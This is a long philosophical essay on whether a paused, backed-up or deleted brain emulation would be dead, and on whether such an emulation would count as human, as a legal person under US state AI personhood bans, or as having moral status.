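If the data centre lost power, the emulated woman would stop thinking. If her operators had saved her state first, they could restart her a week later, and she would finish the sentence she had begun. It is hard to say whether she would be dead in between, because people formed their ideas of death around bodies that hardly ever started again after stopping. In several medical cases, bodies now do start again, and the disputes about those cases also apply to software.

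### The law in the United States

Under the *Uniform Determination of Death Act*, a model law from 1980, a person is dead after either "irreversible cessation of circulatory and respiratory functions" or "irreversible cessation of all functions of the entire brain, including the brain stem". Doctors must judge both by accepted medical standards. Pope reports in *Brain Death Statutes* that 40 of 56 US jurisdictions have adopted the Act and that the other 16 have similar rules.

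There are two tests for death because of the mechanical ventilator. Before the 1950s, when either the brain or the heart stopped working, the other soon did too, so nobody had to choose between the tests. A ventilator can keep blood and air moving through a body whose brain has stopped working. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Death* gives the case of Jahi McMath. Doctors declared her dead by the brain test under California law in 2013, and again by the heart and lung test under New Jersey law in 2018.

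The Uniform Law Commission, which drafts model laws for the states, began revising the Act in 2020 and gave up in 2023. *The Enigma of Brain Death*, a commentary from the Hastings Center, a bioethics institute, explains why. The 1980 Act assumed that the brain holds the body's functions together, so that the rest of the body soon dies without it. During the revision, it became clear that a body can live for years after a diagnosis of brain death, and the commissioners could not agree on what this implied. The Commission's *Drafting Committees* lists the project as "not currently active", so the 1980 wording stands.

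The Act doesn't fit an emulation, which has no lungs or brain stem to fail. A court could apply it only by analogy, perhaps by treating the running program as the counterpart of a working brain. Whether the emulation was dead would then depend on how the court interpreted the word "irreversible".

### "Cannot" and "will not"

The Uniform Law Commission's *Uniform Determination of Death Act (20__)* (2023), a discussion draft that the Commission never approved, offered a choice between keeping "irreversible", which it explains as "cannot be reversed", and using "permanent", meaning "will not be reversed".

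Hospitals already rely on the difference between permanent and irreversible loss of circulation when they take organs from donors whose hearts have stopped. AP's *More organs are being donated after the heart stops, not brain death* (2026) reports that these made up 49% of deceased donors in the United States in 2025, up from 2% in 2000. After the family chooses to end life support and the heart stops, doctors wait five minutes to be sure that it won't restart by itself, then declare death. Sometimes a bypass machine could still restore circulation, so the loss isn't necessarily irreversible, but it is permanent because the patient or family has decided against using one.

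"Cannot" is also ambiguous. A doctor may be unable to restart a patient's circulation because it is physiologically impossible, because the hospital has no bypass machine, or because the patient has refused one. Omelianchuk and DeGrazia (2026), in *Notes to The Definition of Death*, warn readers not to assume that their use of "irreversible" has any one of these meanings. Critics of the "permanent" standard say that it confuses the patient's condition with other people's reasons for not trying to reverse it.

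A newer procedure has made that criticism harder to answer. In normothermic regional perfusion, surgeons attach a pump to the donor minutes after the declaration of death and restore blood flow to the organs to preserve them. WBJB's *An organ transplant controversy tests 'the dead donor rule'* (2026) quotes the bioethicist Lainie Friedman Ross, who says surgeons are taking organs from people who are "no longer dead". Surgeons clamp the vessels to the head to keep blood from the brain, but one transplant surgeon, Claire Morgan, says teams have seen signs of life when blood reached the brain anyway. National guidelines that take effect on 6 December 2026 tell surgeons to cut openings in those vessels too, so that any blood that gets past the clamps drains away. Raymond Lynch, the federal official responsible for transplants, considers the procedure ethical and safe if surgeons do it properly.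 But because the pump restarts circulation, the claim that the donor is dead now depends on the brain, which is why surgeons block its blood supply.

The gap between "will not be reversed" and "cannot be reversed" can last much longer for a stopped program than for a body. A body without circulation decays, so a loss that nobody reverses soon becomes one that nobody can reverse. But if the operators kept copying the woman's file to fresh disks, they could restart her after a thousand years. By the "irreversible" standard she would not be dead during that time, but by the "permanent" standard she would be dead as soon as it was true that nobody would ever restart her, even though the file had not changed.

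Hershenov rejects both standards in *The Problematic Role of “Irreversibility” in the Definition of Death*. If death means that no available technique could revive someone, two people in the same physical state could be dead in a poor hospital and alive in a rich one. Frozen patients on their way to a clinic could become dead because the last technician who knew the procedure had died. If death means that nobody will revive the patient, a future event determines whether the patient is dead now, and Hershenov objects that this would be backward causation. He allows that later events can determine whether a battle was the start of a world war, but not whether the battle took place. A defender of the "permanent" standard could reply that "dead" is more like "the start of a world war". That avoids backward causation but concedes that "dead" doesn't describe what has happened inside the patient.

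Hershenov prefers an account adapted from Lawrence Becker, on which an organism is dead once its vital functions have stopped and it can't restart them by itself. On this account, paramedics bring people back from the dead every day. Gert (2006), in *Death*, says instead that death is irreversible by definition, so anyone who is revived had only seemed to be dead.

Becker's test works badly for an emulation because it isn't clear what "by itself" covers. If an operator has to press a key to restart the woman, she dies at every pause. If the server restarts its programs automatically after a power cut, she may never have died, depending on whether the server counts as part of her. Whether the same interruption is a death could therefore depend on one setting in the machine. Hershenov's argument about organs is more useful. If doctors could reverse a death, he argues, they would wrong the dead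 person by taking organs in a way that prevented the reversal. The same reasoning would protect a stopped emulation's file, whether or not anyone called her dead.

### The organism and the information

Many philosophers and doctors see the legal tests only as ways to detect the death of an organism. *Refinements in the Organism as a Whole Rationale for Brain Death* (Bernat, 2019) defines death as the "permanent cessation of the organism as a whole". The words "as a whole" matter because individual tissues can outlast the coordinated animal they belonged to.

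By this standard an emulation in an ordinary data centre can't die, because it isn't an organism. The philosopher Cody Gilmore, in *What it is to die*, points out that rocks and toasters are neither alive nor dead. To be dead, a thing must have died. A newly built atom-for-atom duplicate of a dead bacterium would not be dead, because it would never have lived. The organism in the emulated woman's history was the original woman, who died when her brain was sliced, if not before.

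But it would be little comfort to the emulation that she couldn't die only because she wasn't an organism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes views on which what dies is a person, not an organism. If the emulation is a person, she could die on those views even though she isn't an organism.

The computer scientist Ralph Merkle, in *Information-Theoretic Death*, offers a standard that fits software more easily. He considers a person dead when the structures that encode memory and personality are "so disrupted that it is no longer possible in principle to recover them". He first published the idea in 1992 to defend cryonics, the freezing of people after legal death in the hope of reviving them. He compares a person whose heart has stopped to a computer that has fallen from a seventh-floor window. The computer no longer works, but its data remain in the magnetic pattern on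 the disk, and with enough effort somebody could repair it. By this standard, a person is dead after cremation.

Merkle notes that synapses stay identifiable for several hours after the heart stops, and suggests that medicine will eventually revive people after such delays. His suggestion goes further than the evidence, because an image that shows where a synapse is doesn't show how strong it was. In *Cryonics, euthanasia, and the doctrine of double effect*, Andrade and Campo Redondo argue that if Merkle is right about death, Thomas Donaldson's plan would not have been euthanasia. Donaldson had brain cancer, and in 1989 he asked the California courts to let doctors hasten his death so that he could have his brain frozen before the tumour damaged it further.

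The words "in principle" carry a lot of weight. Deleting a file from a hard disk usually removes only its entry in an index, and a technician can recover the contents until something overwrites them. Now suppose that the operators had encrypted the woman's only file with an ordinary 256-bit key and lost the key. There are

$$2^{256} \approx 10^{77}$$

possible keys, far too many for any computer to try. But almost certainly only one of them would produce a working emulation, so the information is still there in principle. If the operators had instead combined the file with a random key as long as the file itself and then destroyed the key, every possible file of that length would fit the scrambled version equally well, and there would be nothing left to find. Merkle's standard makes her dead only in the second case, although in practice nobody could bring her back in either.

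### Six events

The table applies the standards to the same events. Its answers for the legal standards assume that a running copy is the counterpart of a working brain. Its answers for the organism standard assume that each running copy is an organism, since otherwise nothing would ever count as having died.

| Event | Irreversible (cannot be restarted) | Permanent (will not be restarted) | End of the organism | Information-theoretic |
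|---|---|---|---|---|
| A pause that the operators intend to end, and do | Not dead | Not dead | Not dead, if a life can be interrupted | Not dead |
| A power cut with the state saved | Not dead | Dead only if nobody will restart her | Not dead, if a life can be interrupted | Not dead |
| A power cut without the state saved, leaving a day-old backup | Dead, unless starting the backup counts as restarting her | The same, and also dead if nobody will start the backup | That copy is dead | Not dead, but a day's memories are gone |
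| The loss of one running copy among several, with its state | That copy is dead | That copy is dead | That copy is dead | Not dead, but what only that copy had learned is gone |
| The deletion and overwriting of the last copy, with nothing running | Dead | Dead | Dead | Dead |
| An exact backup kept but never run, with nothing else running | Not dead | Dead | Not dead, if a life can be interrupted | Not dead |

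The standards disagree most about a backup that nobody ever runs. Merkle would have to say that the woman is not dead as long as the disk lasts, even though she would never have another thought. If what she dreaded about death was never seeing her sister again, then what she dreaded has happened. By the "permanent" standard she is dead, which reflects that loss but leaves out the possibility that somebody could still undo it.

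Perhaps nobody needs a single line between life and death. Some writers discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy would draw several, for different purposes such as organ donation and life insurance. The usual objection is that families would have to get used to calling a grandmother partly dead. The proposal seems quite practical for an emulation. A law could let the woman's sister inherit once the operators had no plans to restart the emulation, and still forbid them to erase the file.

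### Losing one copy, or one day

In the two middle rows of the table, a running copy is lost but much of its information survives elsewhere. If $X$ is the state of the lost copy and $Y$ the states of the surviving copies and backups, information theory has a measure of what has gone, the conditional entropy

$$H(X \mid Y),$$

which is the uncertainty about $X$ that remains for someone who knows $Y$. It is zero if a survivor is identical to the lost copy, and it generally grows as the copies lead different lives. It measures only the quantity of information, so random noise in the simulated neurons counts as much as the memory of a wedding.

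A small loss of this kind resembles amnesia. Hospital sedatives often stop patients from remembering the next hour, but nobody says that the patient who was awake then has died. Someone who restarted the woman from a day-old backup could describe her lost day in the same way. The comparison is imperfect, because the patient's brain carries on after the forgotten hour, while the copy that lived through the lost day does not. It also becomes less convincing as the loss grows. If the copy that became an accountant were lost after ten years of making friends whom no other copy had met, those friends would hardly accept that she had only forgotten those years.

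Someone who thinks that a person is a pattern may care only that a close enough copy survives, while someone who thinks that each running process is a separate subject would say the accountant has died even if a thousand others remain. Koene (2006), in *Scope and Resolution in Neural Prosthetics*, asks whether it would be acceptable to revive many copies of one person, and whether it matters if someone is dead for a time and then alive again. He leaves both questions open, but observes that doctors often revive patients after a few minutes of clinical death and hardly anyone asks whether they are still the same people. Apparently, an interruption alone does not make people doubt that someone is the same person, at least when the same brain starts again.

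### Seeds, tardigrades and frozen embryos

Three entries in the organism column of the table depend on whether a life can be interrupted, and there is biological evidence on this. A tardigrade, an eight-legged animal usually well under a millimetre long, can dry out almost completely and become active again when it gets wet. In 1959 the biochemist David Keilin called this state "cryptobiosis". He applied the word to organisms with no visible signs of life whose metabolism is hardly measurable or has reversibly stopped.

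A metabolism that is hardly measurable is very different from one that has stopped. Gilmore quotes the biologist David Wharton on one of the most sensitive tests, which feeds an organism radioactively labelled glucose and looks for carbon dioxide made from it. The test can detect metabolism at 0.01% of the normal rate, and it finds none in dried nematode worms. This makes it plausible that their metabolism stops completely, but doesn't prove it. A worm metabolising at just below 0.01% of the normal rate would go undetected, and would take about 10,000 years to do a normal year's metabolism.

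Over long periods even that could add up. In 2023 Anastasia Shatilovich and colleagues described nematodes from Siberian permafrost that had revived and bred after an estimated 46,000 years, a figure based on dating plant remains found with the worms. At 0.01% of the normal rate, 46,000 years would amount to 4.6 years of ordinary metabolism, many times the usual lifespan of such a worm. The glucose test used dried worms, not frozen ones, so it can't show that the metabolism of these worms had stopped altogether. Researchers in Israel have grown a date palm from a seed about 2,000 years old, but a dry seed at ordinary temperatures may not be completely inactive either.

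Frozen human embryos suggest that a living thing can stop almost completely without dying. Clinics keep them in liquid nitrogen at −196°C, where there is no liquid water and the chemistry of a cell has effectively stopped, so they do almost nothing that a biologist would call living. In 2025 an American woman gave birth to a boy from an embryo that a clinic had frozen in 1994.

Philosophers disagree about whether a cryptobiotic organism is alive. Some hold that it is, because it can resume its activity, and others say that it is dead. Gilmore thinks it is neither. In his view, being alive means actively using matter and energy to maintain oneself, and dying means losing both this activity and the capacity for it. A dried tardigrade has therefore stopped living, but it dies only if something like a falling rock destroys its capacity to start again. In *Death*, Feldman likewise says that an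 organism in suspended animation ceases to live but may not die. In *Notes to The Definition of Death*, DeGrazia (2021) says that a frozen human would seem to be neither alive nor dead.

Gilmore supports his account of "alive" by comparing living with digesting and breathing, which an organism does only while it is active. He admits that this argument isn't conclusive. Someone could equally compare being alive with being fertile, which is a capacity. But both sides can agree that the embryo in liquid nitrogen is not dead, which is what matters for an emulation.

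The evidence also bears on a disagreement about whether a living thing's self-maintenance can stop and restart. Boden, who requires living things to maintain their own bodies, doubts that the upkeep must be continuous. If biochemists found that freezing interrupts it completely, she would accept the interruption, since people already speak of suspended animation and don't call a spore dead while it can still become active. Maturana and Varela allow no interruption. They say that a living thing that stops producing itself suffers a loss of unity and identity, "that is, death".

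The frozen embryo supports Boden, because cold can hold a cell together after it has stopped producing itself. Maturana and Varela have good reason to connect the end of self-production with disintegration, since an ordinary warm cell falls apart when it stops maintaining itself. They could insist that the embryo died in 1994 and that a new organism with the same parts began when the clinic thawed it, but the only reason to say so would be their definition.

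A paused emulation resembles a frozen embryo in the important respects. Its organisation is intact, nothing needs repair, and it would carry on from where it stopped. The comparison is closest when the paused program stays in the computer's working memory, although a power cut would then erase it. It is weaker when the emulation is a file on an unplugged disk, because someone has to supply a computer to run it, whereas an embryo contains the machinery that restarts its metabolism as it warms.

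The philosopher Peter van Inwagen compares a life to a parade, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports. A parade can halt at a crossing and then continue. If the marchers went home and other people in the same costumes walked the rest of the route the next day, many would call that a second parade. Restarting the woman on the machine that paused her is like the halt, and loading her file on a different machine is more like the change of marchers. A functionalist would reply that minds differ from parades because it doesn't matter which hardware runs them. The dispute is then about whether a person can move to new hardware, and the interruption makes no difference to it.

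### Does an off switch show that software isn't alive?

De Collibus (2023), as summarised by Hintze, argues that language models are not living things, partly because they can be switched off and restarted without being alive or dead. Someone could make the same argument about an emulation.

Tardigrades can be stopped by drying them out and restarted by adding water, and they are plainly alive while they are active, so a thing that can be switched off and on can still be alive. An off switch could show at most that a thing is neither alive nor dead *while it is off*. A toaster is neither at any time, but not because of its switch, since a toaster without one would be no more alive. If an emulation isn't alive while it runs, that is because it lacks something like a metabolism.

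Boden says that if virtual creatures really were alive, they "would have died" once somebody unplugged their computers. That is true if nobody had saved their state. If somebody had, her own view of frozen spores suggests that the creatures would be in suspended animation.

### Hardware whose knowledge dies with it

Backups are possible because any suitable digital computer can load the woman's file and run it in the same way. In a 2022 paper, *The Forward-Forward Algorithm*, the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton considers giving up this interchangeability. He calls the alternative "mortal computation", because what a machine has learned is useful only on that machine and is lost when the hardware fails.

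The reason for giving it up is to save energy. A digital chip spends many switching operations on each multiplication so that every chip gets exactly the same answer. An analogue circuit can multiply much more cheaply. If a voltage $V_i$ represents the activity of artificial neuron $i$, and the conductance $G_{ij}$ of a component represents the strength of its connection to neuron $j$, the current that arrives at $j$ is

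$$I_j = \sum_i V_i G_{ij}.$$

The physics of the circuit does the multiplying and adding, but no two components are manufactured exactly alike. Hinton proposes letting each machine learn with its own irregular parts, so that it adjusts to their peculiarities. Copying the learned settings to a second machine would produce different behaviour, because the second machine's parts have different peculiarities. Its owner would instead have to train it to imitate the first machine's responses, a process Hinton calls distillation.

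Putting an emulation on such a machine would be hard, because the scan produces a file and a mortal machine can't load one directly. Engineers might run the woman digitally and train the analogue machine to respond as she did. But training on her responses alone might copy only what she says and does, as with the diary-trained language model. The engineers would also have to match the analogue machine's internal states to hers and check that they had succeeded.

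If it worked, her position would be closer to an ordinary person's. She could not be exactly backed up or copied, and destroying her machine would erase everything she had learned since her last distillation. Switching the machine off might not harm her, because some analogue components keep their settings without power. A power cut could pause her but erase a digital emulation that nobody had saved. Hinton's word "mortal" refers to hardware failure, not loss of power.

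Her mortality would not be absolute either. A technician with fine enough instruments could in principle measure every component of the machine, including its peculiarities, and build a digital model of the whole. That would be expensive, but the engineers did the same to her brain. A brain is also hardware, and its knowledge normally dies with it. Whole brain emulation assumes that somebody can read that knowledge out first.

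## Would an emulated mind be human, and would its treatment depend on that?

Suppose the emulated woman asked a court to stop her operators from erasing her last file. The operators might reply that only humans have rights and that she isn't one. "Human" could mean a member of the species *Homo sapiens*, a living human body, a being with a human kind of mind, or someone the law treats as a human being. An emulation could be human in some of these senses but not in others.

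### Ancestry

Belonging to the human species depends largely on ancestry. A baby conceived in a laboratory dish belongs to *Homo sapiens* because the egg and sperm came from people. The emulation has no parents in this sense. Engineers made her by copying a brain, and copying an animal's brain doesn't give the animal offspring.

The emulation's electricity supply has nothing to do with this, and her chips have little to do with it. Suppose a laboratory assembled a baby from raw chemicals, gave her an ordinary human genome and raised her on ordinary food. She would have the right material and fuel but no ancestors, so a strict test of descent would exclude her too. Many people would find that absurd and would prefer to go by her genome, or by her ability to have children with other humans. The emulation would fail those tests as well, partly because of her substrate, since silicon chips have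 no DNA and can't conceive.

### The human animal

Olson, who asked which thing in a computer was supposed to be alive, is best known for a view about people called animalism. It holds that each of us is an animal, a biological organism of the human kind. He defended it in his 1997 book *The Human Animal*, and the usual argument for it is short:

1. A human animal is sitting in the woman's chair.
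2. That animal is thinking, because it has a working human brain.
3. The woman is the only thing thinking in that chair.
4. So the woman is the animal.

Anyone who rejects the conclusion must either explain why an animal with a healthy brain can't think or accept that two thinkers are sitting in the chair and that the woman can't tell which one she is.

If a person is an animal, she exists for as long as that animal is alive. She could lose every memory and still exist, but she could not be transferred anywhere as data. On this view, the scan used to make the emulation killed her, and the emulation is someone or something else that has her memories.

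The main objection to animalism comes from imagined transplants. If surgeons moved the thinking part of a woman's brain into another body, most people would expect her to wake up there. An animalist has to say that she stayed behind and lost an organ, as a kidney donor does. Olson answers that our practical concerns may follow memory and character even when identity doesn't. This answer makes animalism easier to accept but less important to someone considering emulation. The woman could believe that an emulation would not be her and still care about its future nearly as much as her own.

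Animalism is a claim about what we are, and Olson accepts that it is compatible with the existence of persons who aren't animals, such as gods or intelligent robots. An animalist could therefore regard the emulation as a person, though not as a human organism.

An organism's energy source doesn't determine whether it is human. A baby fed through a vein is a human organism, and so is a person who eats protein made with electricity. The organism's material matters more. A human body can include a pacemaker and a steel hip, but its own living cells have to keep it going. An emulation in an ordinary data centre isn't an organism. If she had an artificial body that maintained itself, she might be part of an organism, but it would be a new kind.

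### A human kind of mind

The economist Robin Hanson describes a society of emulations in *The Age of Em* (2016), and he thinks of its members as human. They would remember human childhoods, have human personalities, make friends, fall in love and worry about their jobs. Hanson therefore uses what social scientists know about people to predict how emulations would live. The best case for calling emulations human is that we could understand them in this way. Someone who had exchanged letters with the emulated woman for a year would use their knowledge of people to understand her, and knowing how processors work would hardly help.

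Linssen and Koene (2025), in *Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity“ Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, agree that an emulated individual would be "a person just like you or I" with an electronic substrate, and write that it might have a claim to human rights. Both work for Carboncopies, and they assume that emulation will succeed, so the paper isn't evidence that it would. The paper is more useful for explaining how a copy could fall short. If the software that traces neurons missed some synapses, for example, the emulation could lose memories, much as a person with amnesia does. Greater accuracy also requires more computation, and halving the time step of the simulation typically doubles the amount. Linssen and Koene expect different companies to offer copies of different quality, and worry that only rich people could afford the best.

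Having a human mind would then be a matter of degree. People with amnesia have human minds, so an emulation with gaps in its memory could have one too. Deliberate changes are harder to judge. Linssen and Koene mention that engineers might not want to reproduce the brain's limited oxygen supply. Few people would call an emulated woman less human for lacking that limit. If the operators also removed her need for sleep, her fear of death and her attachment to her sister, her mind would at some point stop being human, but it's hard to say when.

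Substrate and energy supply matter to this sense of "human" only if they change how the emulated person thinks. If Chirimuuta is right that much of the brain's chemistry carries information, an emulation that left out that chemistry might not have a human mind, because its thinking would have changed. A biological brain altered in the same way would have the same problem.

### Human cells that aren't human beings

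Human material isn't enough to make something a human being. In 1951 doctors in Baltimore took cells from Henrietta Lacks's tumour without her knowledge. Laboratories around the world still grow the descendants of those cells, called HeLa cells. They are alive, feed on glucose and come from a human being, yet nobody thinks throwing a dish of them away is murder. In 1991 two biologists proposed that HeLa cells were a new species, because they live independently and no longer have the normal number of human chromosomes.

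HeLa cells don't think, so brain tissue makes a better comparison. A brain organoid is a ball of human brain tissue, usually a few millimetres across, that researchers grow from stem cells. In 2019 Cleber Trujillo and colleagues reported that organoids grown for several months produced electrical waves that shared some features with recordings from premature babies. This resemblance is a reason to be careful with organoids, but it doesn't show that they feel anything. They have no senses or body and lack much of a brain's structure.

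Other researchers have connected human neurons to computers. Brett Kagan and colleagues (2022) grew about 800,000 human or mouse neurons on a grid of electrodes and linked them to a simple version of the video game Pong. Electrical signals indicated the ball's position, and the cells' activity moved the paddle. The cells received a predictable signal after a hit and a random one after a miss. Within five minutes, the cultures were keeping the ball in play for longer. Kagan's group called the cultures sentient, meaning that they sensed their surroundings and adapted to them. Many scientists objected that readers would take the word to mean the cells had feelings. Kagan's company, Cortical Labs, has since begun selling a computer containing living human neurons.

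The neurons on the chip are made of the same material as a brain and run on glucose, but they can't remember a childhood or petition a court. The emulated woman can do both without cells or glucose. If the operators want to say that she isn't human because of what she is made of, they would have to define a human being as a whole organism made of human cells, since having human cells doesn't make the neurons on the chip human. That definition depends on how a body is organised as well as on its material.

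### Who is a person in law

In law, a "natural person" is an individual human being, but there are other legal persons too. Liebman (2026), in *Legislating Nonpersonhood*, describes the two main theories of legal personhood. On the orthodox theory, a legal person is anything that has legal rights or duties. On the bundle theory, personhood is a cluster of particular rights and duties, such as being able to sue or being liable for harm. Neither theory requires a legal person to be human or alive. Companies, cities and ships have counted as legal persons, and so does the Whanganui River in New Zealand.

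No court has recognised an AI system as a person. Saudi Arabia announced in 2017 that it had given citizenship to a robot called Sophia, but it never published any documents, and Liebman thinks this was probably a publicity stunt.

Several US states have ruled the idea out. Idaho was first, in 2022. Tammy Nichols, who sponsored the bill, originally proposed to deny personhood to "animals", then changed the word to "nonhuman animals". If animalism is true, and each of us is an animal, her first version would have denied personhood to humans too. Utah followed in 2024. Walt Brooks, who sponsored the bill there, told a committee that it equated personhood with being human, "and that's it", but companies are still legal persons in both states.

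Idaho and Utah have such laws, and Tennessee probably does too. AI Frontiers' *It’s Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* lists these three and North Dakota, but Liebman points out that North Dakota's legislators removed the ban from their bill before passing it, leaving only a general definition of "person". Tennessee's bill was awaiting the governor's signature on 26 April 2026, according to AI Law Wiki's *News State AI Legislation Week April 24 2026* (2026), and AI Law Wiki's *News Tennessee AI Bills Signed April 2026* (2026) includes it among the bills he signed. However, The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) still described it as pending two months later.

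The Regulatory Review also listed bills in Ohio, South Carolina, Washington and Missouri, and reported that Oklahoma's House had passed one by 94 votes to 2 in March. AI Frontiers lists another in Wisconsin. Some of these bills may have lapsed, because many state legislatures end their sessions in spring. The table gives the wording most relevant to an emulation.

| State | Status | Wording | Would it cover an emulation? |
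|---|---|---|---|
| Idaho | In force since July 2022 | No personhood for "artificial intelligence" or "inanimate objects", neither of them defined | Probably |
| Utah | In force since May 2024 | No granting or recognising of personhood in the same two categories, among others; "human being" means a member of *Homo sapiens* | Very probably |
| North Dakota | Enacted in 2023 | A general definition of "person", with no ban | Not by name |
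| Tennessee | Probably enacted in April 2026 | AI is outside the legal meaning of "human being", "life" and "natural person" | Yes, if an emulation is AI |
| Ohio | Bill, pending in June 2026 | AI includes software "capable of simulating humanlike cognitive functions" | Yes |
| Missouri | Bill, pending in June 2026 | AI is non-sentient and has no "traits of living beings" | Yes, if an emulation is AI |

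### How a lawyer might read the definitions

Neither Idaho Statutes' *Personhood Status* nor the Utah Legislature's *Legal Personhood* (2024) defines "artificial intelligence". The woman's lawyer could start by arguing that only her hardware is artificial, because her intelligence developed naturally in a brain over several decades and the engineers merely copied it. This is a reasonable reading of the words, but a judge would probably also consider what the legislators intended. Brooks wanted personhood to be for human beings, and Utah's definition of a human being refers to species.

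In Idaho, the lawyer might do better to argue from the word "granted", since the statute forbids granting personhood to an AI. If the emulation is the same person as the woman whose brain the engineers scanned, she has been a legal person since birth and nobody needs to grant her personhood. The court would first have to accept that she survived the destruction of her brain, which is one of the law's tests for death. In Utah the argument fails even if she did survive, because the law there also forbids courts to "recognize" personhood in an AI.

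Both states also exclude inanimate objects. "Inanimate" ordinarily means lifeless, so here the definition of life could matter in court. The server is an inanimate object, but a process running on it may not be an object at all. If she had an artificial body that built and repaired itself, her lawyer could argue that it wasn't inanimate. Utah's list ends with any other nonhuman member of a "taxonomic domain". Domains are the broadest groups into which biologists sort organisms, and she belongs to none of them, so that clause wouldn't apply.

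It is harder to argue that an emulated person falls outside the definition of AI in the Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469*. The bill covers software that simulates human cognitive functions and gives learning and problem solving as examples, yet some software actually learns. If that learning counts under the definition, so would hers, even if, as a functionalist might say, she really has these functions and doesn't merely simulate them.

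The Missouri House of Representatives' *HB 1769* would go beyond legal rights and declare AI systems non-sentient for all purposes under state law. A legislature can decide who may own a house or bring a lawsuit, but it can't settle by vote whether a system feels pain. Tennessee's exclusion of AI from "life" likewise only stipulates how the state's courts will use the word. The Regulatory Review overstates the problem when it complains that such laws close the question permanently, since legislators can repeal them. But people who had already decided that a being can't feel would have little reason to check.

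Straight Arrow News' *States rush to deny AI personhood* reports that lawmakers and legal experts fear companies would use AI persons to escape responsibility for harm. If a company's software were a person, the company could blame the software. This is a better reason for the bans than the claim that AI can't feel, and a good reason to keep the owners of ordinary software liable. But it is a weaker reason to deny an emulation all rights, because a law could give her rights and still hold her operators responsible for what they made her do.

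The Nonhuman Rights Project, an animal-rights group that once went to court on behalf of an elephant in the Bronx Zoo, is challenging Utah's law. Its *Complaint for Declaratory Relief* (2025) calls the law "vague and unconstitutional on its face". Liebman reports that the complaint relies partly on the separation of powers between legislators and judges. If the group won, courts could again consider claims like the woman's, but they might still reject them.

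None of the wording in the table mentions where a system gets its energy. Energy comes up in the legal debate only as a possible drawback of personhood. Liebman notes the worry that billions of AI persons could drain resources if they had a right to "electric nourishment". A right to electricity would matter more to an emulation than a right to food.

### What moral status rests on

Legal personhood and moral status don't always go together. A company can sue although nobody owes it kindness for its own sake, and people can wrong a dog even though it can't sue. Philosophers disagree about what gives a being moral status, and the main theories lead to different conclusions about an emulation.

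**Sentience.** Bostrom and Yudkowsky (2011), in *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, define sentience as the capacity for experience, such as the ability to feel pain. The argument for making sentience the test of moral status is that pain is bad for any creature that feels it, however simple and whatever its species. It is wrong to hurt a mouse without a good reason, whether or not it can reason or is related to us. If the emulated woman can suffer, she has moral status for the same reason, but if she has no experiences, this argument gives her none. Her status then depends on the unresolved dispute about consciousness, and Thagard's doubts about the moral status of machines follow largely from his view of that dispute.

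**Being alive.** The philosopher Paul Taylor argued in *Respect for Nature* (1986) that every living thing has a good of its own. Drought is bad for a tree even if nobody has a use for the tree, whereas rust is bad for a car only because people want to drive it. Taylor concludes that we owe the tree respect. On this view, an emulation in an ordinary data centre has no status as a living thing, but one in a self-maintaining body might. However, tapeworms and bacteria also have a good of their own, and few people think they need to justify taking an antibiotic. Life might give a being some small claim on us, but it doesn't explain why killing a person is so much worse than killing a tree. Something else, such as the capacity to suffer, could also give lifeless things a claim on us.

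The best argument for basing moral status on species membership is that it protects every human. Newborn babies and some adults with severe brain damage can't reason, but most people think they matter as much as anyone else. If being human is what counts, their protection doesn't depend on their ability to reason. Utah's law similarly protects human organisms that don't yet have minds. *Legal Personhood of Potential People* reports that state policy gives "unborn persons" the same right to life as people who have been born. The law excludes minds without a human organism, such as emulated ones.

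Defining species membership by ancestry would exclude the emulation. But shared ancestry doesn't seem important enough to decide who may be tortured. People who think species matters morally usually give a further reason. Bostrom and Yudkowsky mention one version, that a being can have moral status because it belongs to a kind whose members are normally sentient or sapient. This covers the baby, but it could also cover the emulation, because emulations of adults would normally be able to reason.

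Another proposal is that a being can gain status through its relationship to someone who already has it. The woman's sister might love the emulation, which would give other people a reason to treat it well. But that love would be a poor basis for the woman's own rights, because they would weaken if her sister stopped caring.

**Personhood.** In this debate, a person is a being with what Bostrom and Yudkowsky call sapience, which includes self-awareness and acting for reasons. Such a being has plans that death would cut short, and others can wrong it without causing pain, by lying to it or forcing it to work. A faithful emulation would reason and plan as the original woman did. If self-awareness means only the ability to think about oneself, she would be a person whether or not she had feelings. If it means conscious awareness, whether she is a person depends on the same dispute as whether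 she is sentient. Bostrom and Yudkowsky conclude that an AI with both sentience and the sapience of a normal adult would have the same moral status as a human being. But if personhood were the only test of moral status, newborn babies would have none.

These grounds are compatible. Sentience could be enough for some moral status, and personhood could add to it. This view explains most people's judgements about mice, adults and trees. If it is right, the most important thing to find out is whether the emulation is conscious.

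### Different material, same experience

Bostrom and Yudkowsky's Principle of Substrate Non-Discrimination concerns two beings that have "the same functionality and the same conscious experience". If they "differ only in the substrate of their implementation", the principle holds that they "have the same moral status". Writing $F$ for what a being can do, $C$ for its conscious experience and $M$ for its moral status, the principle applies to beings $x$ and $y$ whose only other difference is their substrate:

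$$F(x) = F(y)\ \text{and}\ C(x) = C(y)\ \Rightarrow\ M(x) = M(y).$$

They defend it by comparison with racism, because they think that whether a being is made of silicon or carbon matters no more in itself than skin colour does. *Ethical Principles in the Creation of Artificial Minds* (Bostrom, 2001) gives an earlier version, which first calls substrate "morally irrelevant" and then limits this to cases where substrate makes no difference to functionality or consciousness. The later version includes both conditions from the start.

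The principle assumes that the two beings have the same experience and doesn't give any reason to think that a person and an emulation ever would. Bostrom and Yudkowsky say that it doesn't imply that a computer could be conscious, and that substrate can matter morally if it affects sentience. Godfrey-Smith, who thinks that a computer's inner workings differ greatly from a brain's, could accept the principle and deny that it will ever apply. The comparison with racism depends on the same assumption. Skin colour doesn't affect whether someone can feel pain, but functionalists and biological naturalists disagree about whether being made of silicon does.

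Even so, the principle rules out saying "I know that she suffers just as I do, but she is made of silicon, so it doesn't matter." The woman's operators could not present that reply in court as a moral argument. The principle also rules out the same reply about her electricity. Two identical servers could run identical emulations, one on solar power and the other on coal. If replacing a brain's entire material makes no moral difference when the experience is the same, then replacing its power supply makes no moral difference either.

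Under a second principle, Bostrom and Yudkowsky's Principle of Ontogeny Non-Discrimination, two beings with the same functionality and experience have the same moral status if they differ only in how they came to exist. Their example is a cloned human baby. People who think cloning is wrong generally still accept that the baby would matter as much as any other. If the principle is right, being made by engineers doesn't lower the emulation's moral status.

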